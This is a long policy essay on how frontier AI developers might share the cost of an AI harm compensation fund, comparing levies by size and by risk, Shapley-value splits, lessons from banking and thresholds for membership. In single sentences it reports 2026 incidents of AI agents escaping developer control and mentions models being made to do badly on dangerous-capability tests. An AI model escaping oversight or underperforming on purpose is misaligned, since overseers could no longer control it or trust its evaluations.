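# Apportioning contributions to an AI harm compensation fund by each developer's share of risk

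## What a compensation fund for AI harm is, and why the split matters

A compensation fund collects money from an industry and pays it to people harmed by that industry's activity. Companies that receive oil by sea have financed one for tanker spills since the 1970s, and German motor insurers finance another for people hurt by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Legal scholars and insurance specialists have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence, financed by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each developer would make a compulsory payment, called a levy, toward the pot, which is the total the fund must collect in a given period. The pot has to be divided among the developers, and one answer is that each should pay in line with the risk it creates.

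Suppose there are four developers, A to D, and an AI agent that D built shuts down a region's power grid, causing $100 billion in harm. D has $40 billion, so after it pays out everything, the victims are $60 billion short. The government turns to A, B and C for the rest, although none of them had any part in the accident.

If the three developers split the $60 billion bill equally, each owes $20 billion. Suppose they split it by size instead, measured by yearly sales of $45 billion for A, $30 billion for B and $15 billion for C. Then A owes $30 billion, B $20 billion and C $10 billion. They could also split it by expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its cost, summed over all harms. If that figure is $1 billion a year for A, $3 billion for B and $2 billion for C, then A owes $10 billion, B $30 billion and C $20 billion. A, the largest developer and on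 these numbers the safest, pays three times as much under the sales rule as under the risk rule.

### Lawsuits, insurance and funds

Someone who sues for damages normally has to show which company caused the harm and that the company was careless or its product defective. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault, so the person suing doesn't have to prove carelessness. But it doesn't give the company more money to pay with. If a court orders D to pay $100 billion and D has only $40 billion, the other $60 billion goes unpaid.

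Insurance helps somewhat. In return for a premium, the insurer pays D's damages up to the policy limit. But the victim usually still has to show that D is liable, and any damages above the limit can come only from D's own assets.

With a fund, the victim claims from the pool directly. The fund can pay on evidence of the injury and its cause before the dispute over fault is resolved, so the money can arrive sooner. It can also pay when nobody knows whose model was involved, as the German fund does for victims of hit-and-runs. And it can draw on more than one company's assets. The international oil fund, for example, pays when a shipowner cannot, or when the damage exceeds the shipowner's legal limit on liability.

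Existing funds differ in whether they preserve the right to sue. The oil fund supplements the shipowner's own strict liability. New Zealand's 1974 accident compensation scheme replaces lawsuits for the personal injuries it covers, and people who claimed from the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund gave up their right to sue over the attacks. This choice matters a good deal for an AI fund because a developer that can no longer be sued has only the levy to worry about.

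Legal scholars have outlined a version for the European Union. It would cover death, physical injury and mental injury from the AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The companies already responsible for making those systems meet EU safety rules would pay for it, on the reasoning that they profit from the risk and are best placed to reduce it. Leaving property damage to the courts would keep the fund quick and cheap to run, but the fund would then not cover most of the cost of D's grid failure.

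### How the split affects safety

Before any accident, D has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Say the $100 billion catastrophe has a 1-in-25 chance of happening each year, so D's expected harm is $4 billion a year. D can't lose more than the $40 billion it owns, so its expected bill is only $1.6 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would be worth twice its price to society, but D would lose money by buying it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which the threat of damages does not fully deter a company that could never pay them in full. Stricter liability law doesn't solve the problem, because D still can't pay more than it owns.

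A fund can cover victims' uncompensated losses and still make D more careless. Insurers call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because others will bear part of the loss. Suppose a fund replaces lawsuits entirely and collects $10 billion a year, the whole industry's expected annual harm. The four developers would then pay as follows, in billions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Sales | Expected harm | Equal levy | Levy by sales | Levy by risk |
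|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |

D reconsiders the $2 billion safeguard, which would cut the pot from $10 billion to $6 billion. Under the equal levy, D's payment would drop from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion, saving it $1 billion. Under the levy by sales, it would drop from $1 billion to $0.6 billion, saving it $0.4 billion. Both savings are smaller than the $1.6 billion D stood to save when victims could sue, so either levy gives D less reason to take care than lawsuits did. Under the levy by risk, D would save the full $4 billion, so it buys the safeguard. This is the main argument for charging by risk, and it depends on someone knowing that D's figure is $4 billion and noticing when it falls to zero.

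### The situation in late 2026

Insurance against AI harm is getting harder to buy. US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. These policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, not the companies that train it, but the exclusions still affect victims because a hospital or an airline without coverage may not be able to pay them.

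A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but CSIS puts their top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. The paper attributes insurers' retreat to the lack of a ceiling on possible losses, a record of how often losses happen, and information about which models a customer runs and how. It adds that so many businesses rely on the same few models that one failure could set off thousands of claims at once, and pooling works badly when losses arrive together. A compensation fund would face most of the same problems. A compulsory levy would get around insurers' unwillingness to sell cover, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

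Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers, has likewise warned prospective shareholders that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in its share prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later shareholder suits, so the warning is not an estimate of loss. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a far more ordinary claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

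The Trump administration has said that it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports doubts from legal experts, who see few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on whether the developer or the customer running the agent should pay. Some Democrats want to settle part of this by statute. In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed a draft "CLAIM Act", which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

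Support for strict liability has also grown, partly because of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got out of their developers' control. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it to the rule for people who keep tigers, who must pay for any harm the animal does, however good the cage was. He also lists the objections that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Presumably, a developer that has to pay for every misuse of its model would rather do the work itself.

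The most detailed text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), an advocacy group's model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with thresholds that include 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for this partly on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when the record of every design and safety decision is inside the developer's own labs. If several developers contributed to the harmful model, for example if one trained it and another modified it, the victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. That developer could then recover from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

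So the bill's rule for splitting a loss covers only companies that helped to make the model in question. If D built its agent alone, A, B and C owe nothing and the victims are still $60 billion short.

The likelihood of such a shortfall depends on the company. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for many accidents at the bill's $1 billion threshold. But it has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so victims of a very large accident could have to compete with other creditors. A smaller developer would run out of money much sooner.

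By contrast, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in February 2026 that would protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause harm on this scale, and OpenAI publicly backed it (PPC Land, 2026). In a state with such a law, a fund might be the only large source of compensation left for victims.

### Proposals to pool developers' money

Several proposals would have developers pay for one another's accidents, and they differ mainly in who holds the money and when it falls due.

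- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory insurance for each frontier developer, an industry-run pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance above that.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal for shared residual liability, under which the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt developer cannot.
- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines a not-for-profit insurer that the developers themselves would own with catastrophe bonds, which pass part of the risk to investors.
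- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, writing with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, also favours a mutual insurer, and would have it enforce safety standards and review its members' incidents.
- CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on the model of the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents.

Other designs include AI guarantee schemes, which would step in when a liable company fails, and an AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which the government would charge developers according to experts' estimates of their risk. Another design is modelled on the clubs shipowners use to cover each other's liabilities, and would have separate pools for finance, healthcare and recruitment.

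No fund of this kind for frontier AI appears to be in force anywhere, and legislative news from autumn 2026 mentions no bill in Congress to create one. Congress has enacted little AI legislation. In August the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks a selection of federal AI bills, listed only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent.

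### Three tests for a levy

With no working example to copy, a levy on AI developers has to stand or fall on its design. It should meet three tests.

A developer's share of risk is harder to measure than its sales, which appear in its audited accounts. The $4 billion of expected harm listed for D in the table is an estimate, and D has a strong incentive to dispute it.

If a developer makes its models less dangerous, its own payment to the fund should fall by enough to cover the cost of that work.

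A fund may not have enough money to pay victims. If it collects $10 billion a year and a catastrophe causes $100 billion in losses in its first year, it can cover at most a tenth of them unless it can borrow or call for more contributions. It will also fall short if the developer with the largest share has just gone bankrupt.

These tests can conflict. Equal shares require only a list of the developers, but because they don't depend on how much risk each developer creates, D saves only $1 billion by removing a $4 billion danger.

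## Defining a developer's share of risk

The simplest rule divides a developer's expected harm by the industry's total expected harm. D accounts for $4 billion of the four developers' $10 billion in expected harm, so its share is 40 percent and it pays 40 percent of the pot. If a developer's expected harm is *r*, the industry's total is *R*, and the pot is *T*, the developer's share is *r*/*R* and its levy is *T* × *r*/*R*.

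The division is easy, but the fund's designers have to decide what counts toward *r*. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list eight kinds of harm from AI, from strain on local water supplies to catastrophic loss of control, and find a different measurement problem for each. A compensation fund can shorten the list by counting only the harms it pays for. D's share then depends on which harms the fund covers, and would shrink if the fund left out property damage, as the EU proposal does.

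A developer's share of risk also depends on the period the levy covers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back, so a model published in 2026 may still be doing harm in 2030. If the levy covers harm expected in the current year, the developer pays a little each year for as long as it stays in business. It pays much more at the start if the levy covers each new model's whole life, and the amount then depends on a guess about how much harm the model will do in later years.

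The designer also has to choose whether to measure harm before or after safeguards. The sensible choice is harm after safeguards, including the chance that they fail. Suppose C's model could help criminals cause $500 million of harm a year, and C's filters stop 99 percent of it. A levy based on the full $500 million would give C no credit for the filters. A levy based on the remaining $5 million would give C credit, but that figure is right only while the filters work. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds a general way around them, C's expected harm is $54.5 million a year, nearly eleven times as much.

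### Harm with more than one cause

Even with those choices made, the simple ratio assumes that each developer's harm is separate from everyone else's. Suppose criminals use A's model to find weaknesses in hospital software and B's model to carry out the attacks. With only A's model they would cause $10 million of harm a year. With only B's they would cause none, because they would have no weaknesses to exploit. With both they cause $40 million.

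Suppose developer A's model would cause $10 million of harm alone, developer B's would cause none, and the two together cause $40 million. If each developer pays for the harm its model would cause alone, A pays $10 million, B pays nothing, and the fund is $30 million short. If each pays for the harm that would disappear without its model, A pays $40 million and B pays $30 million, so the fund collects $70 million for $40 million of harm.

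In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to the related problem of dividing the gains when several people work together. Applied to harm, a developer's Shapley value is the average amount of harm it adds when developers join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If developer A joins first, it adds $10 million and developer B then adds $30 million. If B joins first, it adds nothing and A then adds $40 million. So A pays the average of $10 million and $40 million, which is $25 million, and B pays the average of $30 million and zero, which is $15 million.

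| Rule | A pays ($m) | B pays ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm each model would cause alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm that would disappear without each model | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Developer A pays for the $10 million it would cause alone, and the two developers split the other $30 million equally because it takes both of them to cause it.

The Shapley value also handles the opposite case, in which either model would have been enough. Suppose scammers could do $40 million of harm with either A's model or B's, and having both would not increase the harm. Each developer can correctly argue that without its model the scammers would have used the other's, so a rule that charges each only for the harm that would disappear without its model collects nothing. Under the Shapley value, each pays $20 million. Such arguments are likely to be common in AI, since criminals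 can often switch models.

Courts have struggled with the same puzzle, for example when two people separately light fires that burn down one house. Under the usual "but-for" test, neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows that this test can also encourage carelessness. If A expects B to be careless, A can be careless too without being liable, so both may stay careless. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez) uses Shapley's method to divide the loss in such cases.

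The method is the same for larger groups, but the work grows quickly. With *n* developers, the fund has to estimate the harm for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of them, which is 15 estimates for four developers and more than a million for twenty. Nearly all of these combinations are hypothetical, such as one in which B's model was never released but A's and D's were. Estimating the harm in such a case requires guessing what the criminals would have used instead.

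The fund's charges add up exactly to the total harm. A developer that adds no harm to any combination of developers pays nothing, and two developers that always add the same amount pay the same. If experts disagree about the estimates, the fund can work out the charges separately for each expert and average them, giving more weight to the experts it trusts more.

### How economists divided the risk of a banking crisis

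The most developed use of the Shapley value for dividing risk is in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted to know how much each bank contributed to the risk of a general collapse. Adding up the banks' individual risks didn't show this, because banks can fail together or cause one another to fail.

*The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) applied the method to 20 large international banks. It measured the risk of the whole system by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.2 percent of outcomes. Each bank's contribution was calculated from its liabilities, its probability of default, and how closely its fortunes followed those of the other banks. The largest bank contributed the most, but the fourth-largest contribution came from one of the smallest banks, which was unusually likely to fail. None of the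 three measures alone was a satisfactory substitute for the full calculation.

They also found that a bank's share of the risk generally rises faster than its size. In an invented system of ten banks that differed only in size, the largest bank was about five times as big as the smallest but carried nearly ten times as much of the risk. They later proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (2016) that this holds when all else is equal. All else isn't equal among AI developers, and in the running example A is both the largest and the safest. The result also depends on whether risk is measured by average losses or by losses in the worst years, a choice that an AI fund would face too. Average losses add up across developers unless their models cause harm jointly. Losses in the worst years depend on how many large claims arrive together, and those are the years in which a fund runs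 out of money.

*Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) distinguishes a bank's contribution to the risk of a crisis from its participation in one, meaning the losses it is expected to suffer when a crisis comes. The paper uses a hypothetical system of five small banks and five large ones, and defines a crisis as losses at a level that the system exceeds once in a thousand cases. In one version, losses reached exactly that level when two large banks failed, so the participation measure assigned all of the risk to the large banks. When the banks were made somewhat more likely to fail together, the crisis became the failure of four small banks, and the measure assigned all of the risk to the small ones. The small banks' contribution changed much less, from 34 to 28 percent. The example is extreme because it defines a crisis by a single level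 of loss and assumes that every failing bank loses the same fraction of its liabilities, but the paper reports that the two measures still differ when that fraction varies.

Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) argue in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* that participation is the right basis for an insurance premium, because it equals what the insurer expects to pay out on each bank's account, and that contribution is the right basis for rules meant to reduce risk. An AI compensation fund is supposed to serve both purposes. The difference matters most when one company's failure works through another. When one bank lends to another and the loan adds to the risk of a crisis, the participation measure in effect charges all of the added risk to the lender, while their version of the contribution measure splits it equally between lender and borrower. In the hospital case, a fund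 that charged each claim to the model that carried out the attack would bill B alone for the extra $30 million. A, whose model found the weaknesses, would owe none of that amount and so would save none of it by fixing its model.

Marginal expected shortfall is a simpler measure in the participation family. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) estimates it from a bank's average share-price return on the worst 5 percent of days for the market. Bear Stearns, the first major firm to fail in the crisis, had beforehand ranked third among large American financial firms on this measure and first on leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. A ranking that combined the two measures put Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch next after Bear Stearns, but the economists chose its weights after they knew how the crisis had turned out, which makes the result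 weaker evidence. Marginal expected shortfall also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the capital shortfalls that regulators found at the biggest banks in 2009, though by then the crisis was well under way.

The method extrapolates from moderately bad days, of which banks have plenty, to a real crisis. AI developers have no comparable record, so an AI fund could use the bank economists' calculations but would need inputs from another source.

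### Why a fixed pot weakens the incentive

A Pigouvian charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is an older way of making companies pay for harm that doesn't involve shares. It is a tax equal to the harm that an activity does to other people. A developer that prevents a dollar of harm pays a dollar less, so it buys every safeguard that costs less than the harm the safeguard prevents. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists versions for AI that would tax data centres' electricity, carbon emissions or computing operations. These taxes would not charge developers for accidents, because two developers that used the same amount of computing power would pay the same tax even if one had far more dangerous models.

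The government sets the rate of a Pigouvian charge and accepts whatever revenue comes in. A compensation fund may instead fix the total first and then divide it among developers, which weakens their incentive to reduce risk.

Suppose three developers, X, Y and Z, have expected harms of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million a year, and the fund needs $100 million. If X cuts its expected harm to $40 million, the industry's total falls to $90 million and X's share falls from 50 percent to 40/90, or 44.4 percent.

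| Developer | Expected harm before ($m) | Levy before ($m) | Expected harm after ($m) | Levy after, fixed pot ($m) | Levy after, pot equal to total harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 40 | 44.4 | 40 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22.2 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

Developer X has prevented $10 million of harm but saved only $5.6 million in contributions, so it would turn down a safeguard that cost $7 million even though the safeguard is worth $10 million to society. Developers Y and Z pay more, although their models are no more dangerous than before.

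The general result follows from the formula for the levy, *T* × *r*/*R*. When a developer lowers its own *r*, it also lowers *R*, and with a fixed pot a lower *R* raises the price of each remaining unit of risk. Differentiating with respect to *r* gives the saving per unit of risk removed:

*T*/*R* − *T* × *r*/*R*² = (*T*/*R*) × (1 − *s*), where *s* = *r*/*R* is the developer's own share.

At the start X has half the risk, so it saves 50 cents for the first dollar of harm it prevents, while Y saves 70 cents and Z saves 80. The developer that creates the most risk therefore has the weakest incentive to reduce it. This problem applies to partial reductions, because a developer that removed all its risk would still save its whole levy, but most safeguards are partial. A fixed pot also discourages developers from sharing safety methods. If Y had shown X how to make its models safer, Y's own levy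 would have risen by $3.3 million.

Sterner and Höglund (2000) derived a similar result for air pollution in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*. Sweden charges large combustion plants 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, then returns nearly all the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce. Each plant gets back a little of its own payment, so its incentive to cut emissions is the charge multiplied by one minus its share of output. This hardly mattered when the scheme began with roughly 200 plants, because a plant with 0.5 percent of output would lose only 0.5 percent of its incentive. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and D, with 40 percent of the risk, would lose 40 percent of its incentive at the margin.

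The dilution disappears if the pot shrinks along with the total risk. When the pot always equals the industry's expected harm, each developer's levy equals its own expected harm, as in the last column of the table, and is in effect a Pigouvian charge. X saves the full $10 million, and Y and Z pay what they paid before.

Making a fixed pot bigger doesn't work as well. For a developer to save a full dollar in contributions on the first dollar of risk it removes, the pot would have to be $200 million for X but only $125 million for Z, so no single pot size gives both the right incentive.

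If the fund needs a fixed sum, it can charge each developer its own expected harm and collect any shortfall separately. Acharya and colleagues propose a tax of this form for banks, in which each bank pays according to its risk, plus a lump sum that doesn't depend on its behaviour and brings the total to the required figure. With few developers, how the fund divides the shortfall matters. If X cuts its expected harm by $10 million and X, Y and Z split the resulting shortfall equally, X pays $3.3 million of it and saves only $6.7 million. X saves the full $10 million only if it pays no part of the shortfall it created by becoming safer.

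A pot that is too large for the risk causes the opposite problem. When A, B and C split the $60 billion bill from D's grid failure by expected harm, C owes $20 billion. If C could cut its expected harm from $2 billion a year to $1 billion before the fund worked out the shares, it would owe $12 billion. It would save $8 billion by removing $1 billion of annual risk, or by persuading the fund that it had. A bill for a past accident can't shrink when the developers become safer, so the fund should split it according to the shares that applied before the accident.

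### Whether a fair share gives the right incentive

One view of fairness is that developers should pay for the risk they impose on other people. Efficiency, as usually understood, requires that a developer's contribution fall by a dollar for every dollar of harm the developer prevents. The same levy meets both standards when the developers' harms are separate and the size of the fund rises and falls with the total risk.

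When models cause harm together, a fair division of the harm does not give each developer the full incentive to prevent it. Under the Shapley value, A pays $25 million for its part in the hospital attacks. If A made its model useless to the attackers, all $40 million of harm would disappear, but A would save only $25 million, so it would reject a safeguard costing $30 million. To give both developers the full incentive, the fund would have to charge A $40 million and B $30 million, which brings back the $70 million total that seemed unfair.

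A rebate can partly reconcile the two. The fund could charge A $40 million and B $30 million, and give each a fixed rebate of $15 million. They would then pay $25 million and $15 million, which are their Shapley values, and each would still save its full charge by removing its part of the danger. But if A did so, the harm would stop, both charges would fall to zero, and the fund would still owe $30 million in rebates. It would have to lower them, and developers that expected this would have less reason to reduce the danger. The fund can't guarantee the full incentive and also balance its books whatever the developers do.

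Lando and Schweizer reach a more favourable result for the Shapley value, but they assume a negligence rule, under which a company that takes proper care pays nothing. The careless companies then pay for all the harm that their carelessness adds. If that harm exceeds what they save by being careless, at least one of them pays more than proper care would cost it, so it would do better by taking care. This argument depends on a company being able to avoid the whole charge by taking proper care, whereas under a levy on all expected harm, even a careful developer pays for the risk that remains.

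The choice of baseline greatly affects how much harm is attributed to each developer. In one example, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution, but one emits 15 and the other 25, and the harm equals the square of the total, or 1,600. If the smaller polluter had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 975 lower. If it had kept to its limit of 10, the harm would have been only 375 lower. An AI fund could likewise charge only for harm above what a careful developer would cause. This would give developers a better incentive, but the fund would collect nothing for accidents that happen despite proper care, and it would have to define proper care.

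An equal split of joint harm isn't always fair either. If A had warned B about the hospital attacks and B had ignored the warning, most people would want B to pay more. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted Shapley value matches the recommendation that American courts divide a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. If B's weight were twice A's, A would pay its own $10 million plus a third of the joint $30 million, and B would pay the other two-thirds, so each would owe $20 million. The total stays at $40 million, but someone has to choose the weights, which gives the developers another figure to dispute.

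For most harms the equal split is a reasonable default, because it needs no judgement about blame.

### Harm that no payment can repair

Some possible harms are too large for any fund to cover. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, no payment could make up for it, and the developer, its insurers and the fund might no longer exist to pay.

If the shares included catastrophic harms, those harms would outweigh all others. Suppose the fund values the end of civilisation at $1 quadrillion, several years of world output. If A has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it each year, A's expected harm doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion. If the chance is one in 100,000, A's expected harm rises by $10 billion, as much as the whole industry's expected harm from everything else. Nobody can tell from experience which probability is right, yet the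 choice between them would determine who pays for ordinary accidents. Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm "inherently speculative".

The fund could instead count the harm from each accident only up to the most the fund could pay out, say $100 billion. That would keep the shares stable and tie them to the compensation victims could receive. But a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion accident and a 1 percent chance of human extinction would then add the same $1 billion to a developer's expected harm, so the levy would give developers no reason to reduce harm above the cap.

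A separate charge could cover the harm above the cap. The bank tax has a similar structure, with one part for the losses the government insures and another for the damage a crisis does to the wider economy. The money need not go to victims, and Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on AI could pay for inspectors and testing. But the charge's rate would depend on the same speculative probabilities. Faivre and Cen also warn that a company may treat a charge as permission to carry on, which is especially dangerous when the harm is irreversible.

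For these harms, governments need rules that apply no matter how much a developer pays, such as limits on which models it may train or release. The levy can then cover accidents that money can at least partly repair.

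## Deciding which companies must pay

A rule for dividing contributions needs a list of the companies that must pay. Companies A to D are all large developers and clearly belong on the list. It is harder to decide whether to include smaller developers, companies that adapt or run someone else's model, and developers that are abroad or out of business.

### The size threshold

Most AI laws and bills identify frontier developers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, the ARCH Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with the figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. To be covered, a developer must also have a model that can do at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and planning, and that could cause catastrophic harm.

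That capability test suits a lawsuit better than a fund. After a disaster, a court already knows that the model could cause one, but a fund's administrators have to decide who pays before anything has gone wrong.

A sharp threshold also means that a tiny increase in computation can greatly increase what a developer owes. Suppose a fifth developer, E, is expected to cause $300 million of harm a year. It pays nothing if its largest training run took slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but $300 million if the run took slightly more. E will probably stay just below the threshold, where the levy gives it no reason to spend anything on safety.

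The fund could remove the jump by phasing in the levy, from nothing at half the threshold to the full amount at one and a half times the threshold. E would pay $150 million at the threshold, but it would save only 50 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented. It would be better to exempt the first $100 million of every developer's expected harm. E would then pay $200 million, and it would save a full dollar for each dollar of harm it prevented until it reached the exempt amount. The exemption would cost the fund $500 million a year across the five developers, and the fund would still have to estimate the risk of smaller companies to find out whether they owed anything.

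The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would place safety duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Affiliates count toward the totals, so a developer can't move to a lower tier by splitting itself up. A levy with these tiers would rise in several small jumps instead of one big one. But revenue and spending measure what a company can afford, and a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would stay in the lowest tier. The bill is also a long way from being law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September,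 according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ operations. It projects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One remedy is to set the line at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which on Epoch AI's central projection would catch about 11 new models in 2030. But a model that was dangerous in 2026 could then fall below the line because another company had trained a larger one, even though it was still dangerous.

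Smaller models are becoming more capable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Developers can also get more from a smaller model by letting it work longer on each task. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts. None of the legal thresholds the paper compares counts computing done after training. The danger from smaller models is therefore a reason to lower the fund's threshold, even though the number of members is a reason to raise it. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency gains when they review its thresholds, but allows them only to raise the thresholds.

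A capability trigger would follow the danger more closely. A developer would have to join the fund when one of its models passed a test of dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. But a developer that must pay if its model passes has a reason to make the model do badly, so someone else would have to run the test. The most workable arrangement is probably a low computing threshold above which companies must register and submit to testing, with a levy based on expected harm above an exempt amount.

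### Developers, deployers and users

Several companies may stand between a model's developer and the person the model harms. One may retrain the model for a particular job, and another, the deployer, may build it into a product or use the model in its own business. A user then tells the model what to do.

Under the ARCH Act, only frontier developers are liable. That covers each one that trained, enhanced or released the harmful model, or a model it came from. Courts would divide the loss between them according to three factors:

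- how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities caused the harm
- how far each developer was responsible for the way the model was set up when the harm occurred
- how close each developer's actions were to the harm in time and function

The bill does not weight the factors, which concern a single accident that has already happened. A fund would need to turn them into a rule it could apply in advance.

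Deployers, resellers, cloud companies, users, universities and companies that build the model into their own products are exempt unless they are under common control with a frontier developer in the chain. Victims could still sue them under other laws. A practical reason for the exemptions, according to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The bill would void such contracts.

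The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), makes nearly the opposite choice. It covers defective models and would hold liable everyone in the chain whose conduct helped cause the harm. It also adds a fourth factor for dividing the loss, which is how much each party knew, or could find out, about the model's behaviour and risks.

| Party | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
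|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Liable | Liable, unless someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm |
| Company that modifies the model | Liable only if it is a frontier developer itself | Liable if its changes helped to cause the harm |
| Deployer | Exempt | Liable if its conduct helped to cause the harm |
| User | Exempt | Liable on the same terms as a deployer |

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for charging developers alone, which lawyers call channelling. He takes the idea from nuclear power, where the law directs all claims for an accident to one company. He argues that developers can usually prevent an AI catastrophe most cheaply. He cites research showing that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, and as developers come to know more about the models than their customers do.

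Trout's other argument is that insurers can put all their capacity behind one company if only that company is liable. If A, its cloud company and its customer all buy cover against the same accident, insurers could have to pay on three policies at once, so they offer less on each. Trout would also cap the developer's liability. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful, but he offers no measurements to support that figure.

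The nuclear comparison has a weakness, because nuclear law channels claims to the plant's operator, not the reactor's designer. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is both designer and operator, but a hospital that runs a modified copy of someone else's model is closer to being the operator. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that nuclear operators are large companies that can absorb a loss, whereas many companies that deploy AI are small. The party with the most control at the time of an AI accident may therefore have the least money. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison with civil nuclear power but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

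Another objection to channelling is that it is unfair. Germany and Austria contested it when governments drafted the Paris Convention, the 1960 treaty on nuclear liability. Tran explains that the critics thought channelling put efficiency ahead of justice, because a negligent supplier could escape responsibility.

Deployers control much of the risk because they decide which systems an AI agent can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Suppose a power company's use of C's agent carries an expected harm of $10 million a year. Having staff approve every risky action would cost $2 million and cut the expected harm to $3 million. If only C pays the levy, the power company gains nothing by spending the $2 million.

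C can partly solve this through its prices. It could offer the power company a $4 million discount for having the approvals. C's levy would fall by $7 million, leaving it $3 million better off, and the power company would be $2 million better off after paying its staff. The ARCH Act's ban on contracts that shift liability does not appear to prevent such a discount. But C must be able to check that the approvals happen, which is feasible with a few large customers but much less so with millions of small ones.

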